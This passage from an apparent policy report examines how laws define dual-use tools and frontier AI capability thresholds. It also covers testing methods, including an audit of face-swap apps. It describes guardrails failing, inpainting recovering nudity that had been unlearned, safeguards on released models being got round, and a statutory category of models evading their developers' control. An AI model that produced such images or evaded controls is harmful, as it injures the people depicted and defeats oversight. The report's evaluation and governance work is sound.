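Companies have also tried to use the section against products that have little to do with copyright. Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued a competitor whose universal remote worked with them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2004 because opening one's own garage had no reasonable connection to copyright infringement.

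### "Designed or marketed for use"

Drug equipment raised the same problem for local governments. In 1978 Hoffman Estates, a village in Illinois, began requiring a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Licensed shops had to record each buyer's name and address and let the police inspect the list. The Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and smoking accessories, asked which of its goods the rule covered. The village's attorney advised the owner to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". The owner removed pipes and cigarette papers, but also key chains, necklaces, earrings, strainers and glove stretchers.

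The shop sued, and an appeals court found the ordinance too vague, citing as one example a paper clip sold beside *Rolling Stone* magazine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982) and gave "designed for use" and "marketed for use" separate meanings. An item is "designed for use" with drugs if the features its manufacturer gave it make that its principal use. An ordinary pipe does not qualify, but a "roach clip", which holds the end of a cannabis cigarette, does. "Marketed for use" refers to a retailer's deliberate display or promotion. The Flipside had put pipes near books such as *Marijuana Grower's Guide*, so it had fair warning that the ordinance applied.

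The decision supports such wording less than it may appear to. The shop had challenged the whole ordinance before anyone enforced it, so it had to show that the wording was too vague in every application. One clear case, such as the roach clip, defeated that claim. The justices acknowledged that the village's attorney, president and police chief had been confused about what the ordinance covered. They also noted that a stricter standard applies when a vague law threatens free speech, which may matter more in regulating image generators than in regulating pipes.

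### Tools for breaking into computers

Security testers and criminals often use the same software. A password cracker can help an employer find weak passwords or help a thief get into an account. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, covers any "article", including a program or data, and lists no forbidden features. Liability depends instead on the person's state of mind. It is a crime to make or supply an article intending it to be used for a computer offence, or to supply one believing that it is "likely to be used" for such an offence.

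The belief offence worries security professionals because the Act does not define "likely". Someone who publishes a popular testing tool knows that criminals will download it too. The Crown Prosecution Service reduces the risk by advising prosecutors to consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and sold through legitimate channels. But this guidance does not change the offence, so an honest developer still depends on prosecutors' judgment.

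Section 3A deals well with misleading labels. Adam Mudd, a British teenager, sold access to Titanium Stresser. The name suggests a tool for website owners to test how much traffic their sites can handle, but customers used it to knock other people's sites offline in more than a million attacks. Mudd pleaded guilty to offences that included supplying an article for use in computer crime, and received a prison sentence in 2017.

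In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty states coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added controls aimed at companies that sold surveillance software to repressive governments. The members defined "intrusion software" in technical terms, as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that it ran instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

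Security researchers objected that this definition also described their own work. To prove a flaw exists, a researcher often writes code that uses it to run outside instructions, then sends the details to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under the American government's proposed version of the rules in 2015, sending those details could have required an export licence, and a delay of weeks leaves users exposed. Hewlett-Packard withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The American government shelved its proposal after receiving many critical comments and went back to negotiate.

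In 2017 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement narrowed the control on software from systems that "operate" or "communicate with" intrusion software to those that provide "command and control" of it. They also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The first change improved the technical description, but the exemptions depend on why people share the information, since a definition based on function alone had not separated spyware vendors from researchers.

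### What each test requires, and how a seller escapes it

The American copyright cases are civil, so the party with the burden of proof there is the copyright owner rather than a prosecutor.

| Test | What the claimant or authorities must prove | Does changing the label help the seller? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use (*Sony*) | The product has no substantial lawful use | No, but a real lawful use does |
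| Promotion (*Grokster*) | Words or acts that encourage the unlawful use | Often, unless other evidence shows the aim |
| Section 1201 | Design, limited other purpose or marketing | Only against the marketing condition |
| "Designed for use" | The maker's features suit it mainly to drug use | No |
| "Marketed for use" | Deliberate promotion for drug use | Usually |
| Section 3A | Intent, or belief that criminal use is likely | Not if other evidence shows intent or belief |
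| Wassenaar | Listed technical functions and an unlicensed export | No, but a redesign may |

Tests based on how a product is marketed are the easiest to apply and to evade. The Flipside could have moved its pipes to another shelf, and a website can delete the word "undress" from its home page. Tests based on function are harder to evade, but they also covered the security researchers.

The new AI statutes borrow from several of these older laws. Texas's "sole intent" rule resembles *Sony* in its effect, since one real lawful aim may be enough to protect the developer. Tennessee's wording on tools designed for a purpose is close to the drug ordinance, and the English offence for "purported" intimate image generators seems close to "marketed for use". England's other offence, on generators of child abuse images, includes the intent half of section 3A but not the belief half, so a supplier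 who merely expects a tool to be used that way would probably not be liable. Minnesota's law is more like section 1201 because it forbids a technical operation, nudifying a picture, whatever the customer plans to do with the result.

The EU's foreseeable-outcome test departs furthest from the American copyright cases. A provider can break the EU rule by leaving out adequate safeguards when misuse is predictable, whereas under *Grokster* and *Cox*, failing to prevent known misuse is not enough for liability. Those cases do not show that the EU test is unreasonable, because the American judges were filling a gap in a statute that did not mention liability for other people's infringements, and they said they were reluctant to create more of it. A legislature can create such liability openly. The majority in *Sony* also feared giving copyright owners control over a product they had not invented,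 but that concern does not apply to a woman who objects to a fake nude of herself, since she gains no commercial power over image generators.

Older tools are a better comparison for an undressing app than for a general model. A judge can inspect the shape of a roach clip, and 321 Studios' program had a part that unlocked discs. A general image model has no separate part for undressing people, because the same weights produce nudes, swimmers and anatomical diagrams. Its "primary" design purpose will normally be just to make images.

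Counting uses does not solve the problem either, and for models with open weights it is impossible. Conger and colleagues estimate that most of the Grok account's pictures were not sexual even at the height of the episode, and those pictures alone would have easily passed the *Sony* test. The test would protect almost any general model, however much harm it did.

Sony's only contact with Betamax owners was at the moment of sale, and the 1984 judgment distinguished Sony from businesses that could control what their customers or performers did. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position, but the operator of a hosted service can refuse requests. Cox, an internet provider, also had a continuing relationship with its customers, but it could not see or directly control what each person did online. The *Cox* decision is therefore a weaker precedent for a company like xAI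 than for another internet provider.

The exemptions that worked for intrusion software would also be hard to write for a general image model. Only a few security research activities needed protection, and researchers could name them. The maker of an image model cannot list all its lawful uses, because users keep finding new ones after release. A law that banned the model except for listed purposes would ban each new use until someone amended the list.

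## How do rules for the most advanced models define dangerous capability?

Legislatures have regulated the most advanced general-purpose models in two steps. First they pick out a class of models by a feature that is fairly easy to check, usually the amount of computation used in training. Then they require the developers of those models to look for certain dangers, explain how they manage them and report serious incidents. These rules contain no list of permitted uses and, for the most part, no list of forbidden ones. Legislatures can base a law on nudification on a kind of picture that nobody should make, but they have no such starting point for a model that writes software, reads contracts and explains chemistry. Even the model's developer may not know before training which of its abilities could help someone do serious harm.

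This order suits a danger that nobody can yet describe well, and it limits the burden to a few large companies. But the second step doesn't apply to a model outside the class, however dangerous that model turns out to be.

### The current definitions

Most of these laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers usually count floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. The figures that recur are 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion, and 10^26, which is ten times as many.

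The EU's AI Act calls the most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also add a model that it considers equivalent in capability or impact. Its criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles.

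In the EU, the legal test is a model's capability, and compute is used as evidence of it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Under the recital, the Commission should adjust the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks).

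California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, selects models by compute alone. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results) and other material changes by the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

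Possible harm enters SB 53 through a separate term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
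- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The wording on cyberattacks covers a model that breaks into a hospital's network on its own, but it seems to leave out a model that helps a human criminal do the same. The statute also excludes information that people can already find in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion serves as a simple test of uplift, meaning how much a tool adds to what someone could do without it.

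New York's RAISE Act now defines these terms in almost the same words (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The original 2025 text also covered smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" if their computing costs exceeded $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That provision, which is not in the amended definition, was aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs.

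Federal definitions have come from presidents rather than Congress. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) covered models that performed well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It used 10^26 operations as an interim threshold, and it counted a model even if the developer had added safeguards. President Trump repealed that order. His own order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is to set the threshold through a classified test of cyber capabilities.

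| Rule | Training compute | Capability | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25, creates a presumption | The legal test for the class | Developers must assess and reduce it |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26, the only test for the class | Developers set their own thresholds | "Catastrophic risk" |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
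| Executive Order 14110 (repealed) | Above 10^26, as an interim test | High performance at risky tasks | Limits which tasks count |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Not mentioned | Cyber capability, on a classified test | Not defined |

### What a definition can measure

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, compares the possible elements of such definitions. Its examples date from 2024, but its analysis applies equally to the newer laws.

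Compute is an attractive measure because developers can estimate it before training and know early whether the law will apply. It is also a single number that inspectors can check if they have access to the records. However, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can become a poor measure of risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and companies can plan their training to stay just below the threshold.

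The size of the model and the amount of training data have much the same strengths and weaknesses. The type of data can provide information missing from these totals. For example, Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

American export controls on supercomputers show how a technical threshold can become outdated. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure also became obsolete, and the institute judged that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

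A definition based on capability avoids this problem because it applies however the developer achieved the result. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the two approaches. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. Legislators later replaced the second part with a requirement that the training cost more than $100 million. Instead of adding cheap but capable models to the bill, the clause now excluded cheap models.

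Nobody can establish "high levels of performance" at a dangerous task as firmly as the number of computing operations used to train a model, and most measurements of capability have to wait until training is over. A capability threshold is therefore easier to apply to a model's release than to its training.

A law that defined the class by risk could leave out a very capable model that is demonstrably safe. But risk is harder to measure than capability because it also depends on who uses the model, what defences exist and how well the safeguards work.

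A definition can also depend on how well regulators understand a model. American chemicals law works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of substances already made in the country, and any substance not on it counts as new and needs approval. Similarly, a model would stop counting as a frontier model once regulators had learned what it could do. This approach suits dangers nobody has thought of yet, but someone still has to decide when a model is familiar enough, and the institute expects officials to need either another proxy or a formal procedure to decide that.

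Finally, a law's criteria can include where and how widely people use a model. The EU counts registered users among its criteria, which makes sense for harms that grow with the audience. The number of users is a poor guide to weapons risk, where one user may be enough to cause harm, and the institute does not think it could serve as a definition by itself.

### The 10^26 line and the models of 2026

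When Biden's order and SB 1047 adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations, the best models had been trained with 5 × 10^25 or fewer, according to the institute, so the threshold was meant to cover the next generation.

Much of the next generation turned out to be more efficient instead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes him as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and relays a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

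The EU would presume that a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, but California's SB 53 would not count it as a frontier model. If its developer has trained another model above California's threshold, the company is still a "frontier developer" and must publish a safety framework if its revenue is high enough. But SB 53's duties for individual frontier models would not apply to this one, so the developer would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it and would only be encouraged to report a serious incident. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" also covers only frontier models, so if this model helped someone kill sixty people, the event would fall outside the definition.

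The gap widens as training becomes more efficient. If, for example, the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. The American threshold would not cover new models with that capability from 2025 onwards, and the EU's presumption would not cover them from 2027. By then, the EU's underlying test might not cover them either, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A new model could help a weapons-maker as much as the 2024 model did, but it would be less capable than the most advanced models of its time.

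Measuring how well a model has trained, rather than how much, does not solve the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures its errors, so lower is better. Kaplan objected that pretraining loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. The table's figures for four OpenAI models come from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a report on his article by the Japanese news site oaoage. The index is Anthropic's combined measure of general capability.

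| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by more than 15 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

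SB 53 counts the operations spent on reinforcement learning, but that may make little difference to which models cross its threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry observers who put all training after pretraining at 10 to 20 percent of the total at the time. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pretraining would reach only 8.75 × 10^25 if the later stages made up a fifth of the total. It could gain a great deal of capability from those stages and stay under the threshold. These models also do better when they have longer to work on an answer, and the compute they use after release does not count towards the threshold.

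Even the amount of compute used in training is open to dispute. Developers often use one model to generate training material for another, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to generate it should count. They ask the same about failed training runs that engineers restart from an earlier point. The EU's recital 111 includes the generation of synthetic data, but California's statute does not mention it, so the same training run could produce two different totals. Outsiders would struggle to check either total. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high.

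California is about to review its definition. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the department's first annual recommendations. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The first two criteria favour compute, as did the third until Kaplan's disclosure. The department stopped accepting public comments six months before that disclosure, but its duty to assess recent evidence should allow it to consider the new figures. The legislature would then have to enact any change, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold.

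### What a benchmark threshold would need

The obvious alternative is a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has adapted the method. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains, it relies on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that places test-takers and tests on the same scale. In the common form of the theory, the probability that a model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is

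P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Because all tasks share a scale, evaluators can estimate a model's ability from whichever tests it has taken.

A statute that covered models scoring "above 145" would have to specify whose index it meant. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and according to notes titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The law would also have to fix the test conditions, including the software tools available to the model and the time allowed for each answer. Otherwise a developer could lower the score by giving the model less time. An independent evaluator would have to run the tests and replace them as models began to answer everything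 correctly.

A general index also averages over abilities, so a model built for biology might score poorly overall and still help design a pathogen. To regulate weapons risk, a law needs a separate threshold for each danger, and the tests for specific dangers are less developed. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role that governments and companies expected them to play.

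For now, combining a compute threshold with capability tests looks better than using either alone. Regulators could require developers to test any model above a low compute threshold, then use the results to decide which further duties apply. The AI Act is already close to this design, although in practice officials rely mostly on its compute-based presumption until they have benchmarks they trust.

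### Thresholds that laboratories set for themselves

California and New York require large developers to define for themselves how capable a model must be before it is dangerous, and to publish those thresholds in a safety framework. Neither state sets a threshold of its own.

These thresholds generally describe what a model would enable someone to do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people "with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons". Under this wording, helping a professional virologist would not meet the threshold, and neither would explaining how a pathogen works to someone who still could not produce or release it.

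The Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, only some of them can use the model, and testers compare the success rates. This is more direct evidence than high marks in a biology exam, which would not show that a model had reached the threshold. If 2 of 50 people succeed without the model and 6 of 50 succeed with it, the rate has tripled, but the difference could easily be chance. If the results were 20 of 500 and 60 of 500, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The company would still have to decide whether a rise from 4 to 12 percent counts as "help", because the threshold does not specify how much help is too much.

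OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets its "high" threshold for biology and chemistry in a similar way, at meaningful assistance to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were last year's model instead, each comparison could show little change while the total increase became very large. For cyber risk, the threshold is a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. Testers could gather evidence by building a realistic company network and recording whether the model breaks in without human help. Unlike SB 53's wording on cyberattacks, this threshold also covers a model that works under a criminal's direction.

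A company can normally release a model that crosses a threshold if it considers its safeguards strong enough. According to the Forum, companies set thresholds by specifying capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. The company itself writes the threshold, judges the evidence and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, although SB 53 requires it to follow the framework it has published.

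### A threshold the government keeps secret

The June 2026 executive order moved some of that judgment to the American government without making the standard public. It gave agencies 60 days to create the NSA's classified test and a voluntary framework around it. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model qualifies as a covered frontier model and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government would choose together. The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release.

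The order's stated rationale is that advanced AI strengthens the country but also raises new security concerns. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarises this as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order does not explain why the test is classified. One plausible reason is that publishing it would show attackers which weaknesses worry the NSA and let developers train their models to score just under the limit. But because the test is secret, developers cannot tell from public documents whether the order covers their models.

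Ten days after the order, and well before the test was due, the government acted by other means. Anthropic had released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get round the model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

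On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter based on export controls. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the department told Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

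Officials cited the company's conduct as well as the model to justify the action. They said they no longer believed Anthropic's assurances about the safeguards. One senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If a widely available model could help people attack computer systems and its safeguards had failed, waiting for a new statute would have been hard to defend. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

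Critics objected more to the method than to the idea that a government might need to stop a model's release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model. The legal basis is also doubtful. An essay for the Harvard Law Review examines the theory that giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export, and notes that the Commerce Department has said potential access alone is not a release of the technology. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

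OpenAI's next release followed a similar course without a formal order. On 26 June the company limited access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. In July the government reportedly approved a wider launch. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the Anthropic case is an implicit threat that makes later cooperation voluntary in name only. He repeats this description in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and adds that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers because it is unpublished.

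The Center for American Progress is a liberal organisation that opposes the administration on many issues, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The order itself disclaims such a system, and Just Security's analysis argues that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing without a basis in statute. Just Security may underestimate informal pressure, however. OpenAI had received no order that it could challenge in court, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer to wait two weeks.

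"Licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 release, since a wider launch waited for official approval. The evidence for a permanent licensing system is weaker, because it consists of two episodes in one month, and no one can settle the question while the framework is unpublished. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main worry is that a president could use an unwritten standard to favour an ally's company, or secretly demand changes to what a model says, which would also raise the question of free-speech limits on licensing. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

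### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a company's characteristics, rather than a model's, should determine whether frontier rules apply. For example, the rules could apply once a company's annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. Financial regulation often works this way, because banks and insurers change their products faster than legislatures can define them.

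Much of the case for regulating large developers rests on the failures of compute thresholds. In September 2024, shortly before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. The small model would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A rule for large developers would cover it anyway, along with the Claude models that Kaplan describes. It would also cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of research secrets or an employee who sabotages a safety system. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so regulators would know which companies to watch.

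The main objection to regulating only large developers is that danger can also come from elsewhere. According to SB 53's own findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. Efficiency gains undermine a spending threshold as well as a compute threshold, since smaller companies can afford cheaper training runs. A rule about developers also would not reach someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that it would, and they present their proposal as the main part of a frontier regime, to which legislatures could add rules on models and uses.

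California and New York already combine a compute test with a revenue test, but in a way that narrows the law. A company with $600 million in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties as a frontier developer, though a pure revenue test would cover it. A company with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents, but it does not need a safety framework, even if investors have given it billions to spend. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would include that company, so spending is a better measure than revenue of who can afford to build a frontier model.

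Rules that first choose which companies to cover still need capability thresholds. A large developer may release dozens of models in a year, including small ones for translation or transcription, and testing each of them for help with biological weapons would be wasteful. Someone has to decide which models need that testing and which results should delay a release.

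## Can it be shown what a model is capable of?

Any rule based on capability eventually requires someone to test a model, and it is much easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. A single forbidden picture proves that the model can produce one, but even after a thousand refusals, the next prompt might still succeed.

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. They may reword requests, supply example images, allow more attempts, connect the model to other software or fine-tune it. Any of these can reveal abilities that plain prompting missed. Mai and colleagues cite research suggesting that inpainting can bring back nudity that a model had seemingly unlearned, so a tester who used only text prompts might pass a model that still produces nudity when editing images. They also describe SafeGen-Bench, a benchmark for video generators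 that pairs harmless text with a harmless image, because the two together can produce a harmful video.

Statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate that testers may have missed. Suppose a service refuses all 1,000 requests in a random sample resembling what its users ask for. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 percent, since a service with that rate would pass this test about one time in twenty. Over a million requests, that rate would produce about 3,000 pictures. The limit holds only for requests like those in the sample, and someone determined to beat a filter will send different ones.

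How hard testers should try to make a model produce prohibited content depends on the rule they are applying. Under a rule based on capability alone, they would have to try everything, including fine-tuning, and almost any image model would eventually fail. To measure propensity, they should use the model as ordinary users would.

### An audit of face-swapping apps

Direct testing works best when testers can lawfully make the forbidden kind of output and recognise it at once. Face-swapping apps meet both conditions if the nude picture shows nobody real. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps. They could test the 155 that ran properly and let users supply both a face and a body. Of the rest, 82 had no face-swapping function, 50 offered only the developer's own pictures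 as bodies, and others handled only video or did not work.

The researchers prepared four pairs of images, covering men and women with light and dark skin. Each pair consisted of a clothed person made with an image generator and a nude body from a website for AI-generated pornography. They used the apps as an ordinary customer would and did not try to defeat any filter. When an app gave an unexplained error, they tried again with clothed images only. If that worked, they counted the earlier failure as a safeguard, and if not, they excluded the app as broken.

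| Nude swaps that succeeded | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| None | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

The guardrails failed at least once in 16 of the other 46 apps, so 125 of the 155 apps produced at least one nude picture.

The partial failures show how much a result depends on the choice of test images. Eight of the 16 apps failed only on people with dark skin, and three only on people with light skin. A tester who tested only on the light-skinned woman would have passed 12 of the 16, including both versions of Reface, which failed on the man with dark skin. Reface was the most popular app in the audit, with more than 100 million installations on Android.

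The 30 apps that blocked everything passed a fairly easy test, because every body in the test was standing, full-length and plainly nude. Their refusals are evidence of a working filter, but they do not show that the underlying software is unable to put a face on a nude body, or that a determined user could not get past the filter.

App stores and regulators would find it easier to read an app's documents than to test it, so the researchers also looked for warning signs there, but found none that helped. No store description mentioned nudification. Among the unsafe apps, 33 percent had terms that banned sexually explicit content, compared with 37 percent of the safe ones. Popularity made no significant difference, and some apps warned users against explicit material but performed the swap anyway. In Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, Zeng called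 the scale of the problem "pretty surprising" and said that neither the developers nor the app stores were taking the necessary precautions.

The 70 percent figure covers apps found with one search term, and an operator can add or remove a filter overnight. Some apps may recognise AI-generated pictures and treat them more or less strictly than photographs. But these doubts hardly matter for the 109 apps that failed every time, because they had the capability and an ordinary customer could use it without special effort.

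### Why the same test is illegal for child abuse images

Testers cannot simply repeat this audit for CSAM. *Evaluation without Generation* explains that in the United States and several other countries, trying to generate such material is unlawful whatever the tester intends, even if the attempt fails. The British charity Internet Watch Foundation (2025) warned in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* that people checking an AI product also risk committing an offence if they inadvertently create criminal images.

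Section 111 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem. It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give a defence to people the government has authorised to test technology. An authorised tester could investigate both a technology's purpose (whether somebody made or adapted it to create illegal material) and its capability (whether people could use it to do so).

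In the House of Lords, the government argued that companies could use the defence to find weaknesses in their models and "design out harmful outputs" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The minister, Hanson, explained in *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower* that an earlier version was limited to child abuse and that the government had widened it to include extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Ministers can charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and make it a crime to break them.

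The defence does not yet protect anyone who produces an illegal picture during a test. Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. In November, Mai and colleagues reported that the government was still working to implement the defence. The United States has no comparable exemption.

The Act's list of offences that the defence can cover includes the offence on generators of child abuse images but omits the one on generators of adult intimate images. A tester might fine-tune a general model to learn how easily it can be turned into an undressing tool. If that amounted to adapting it "for use" as a generator, the tester would have to rely on the offence's own defences, such as acting to prevent or investigate crime. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulations.

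### Testing an adaptor without making a picture

*Evaluation without Generation* comes from researchers at MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a child-safety organisation. They developed a method called Gaussian probing, which looks for specialisation in a model's internal activity. It is designed for LoRA adaptors and for diffusion models, which normally start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The procedure is as follows:

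1. The examiner loads the base model together with the adaptor.
2. The examiner gives the model a block of random numbers drawn from a normal (or Gaussian) distribution, with no text prompt.
3. At each noise-removal step, a program records the activations in a chosen internal layer. Activations are the numbers that the layer computes and passes on.
4. The program averages these activations over all the steps, repeats the process with fresh noise, and averages the results again. This gives a list of numbers called a feature vector.
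5. A classifier compares the vector with those of adaptors whose type is already known, and assigns it to a category.

In symbols, the feature vector for an adaptor Δ is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

where m is the number of noise samples, T is the number of steps, νⱼ is the j-th noise sample, and Hₜ is the set of activations at step t. For example, suppose one number in the layer is 2 and then 4 for the first noise sample, and 3 and then 5 for the second. The averages are 3 and 4, so that entry in the vector is 3.5.

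Averaging removes much of the randomness and leaves the adaptor's typical effect on the model. An adaptor makes a fairly small change to the model's weights, and the activations shift roughly in proportion to that change. LoRA also limits the number of directions the change can take. If harmful and harmless adaptors shift the activations in different directions, a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the entries, may be enough to tell them apart.

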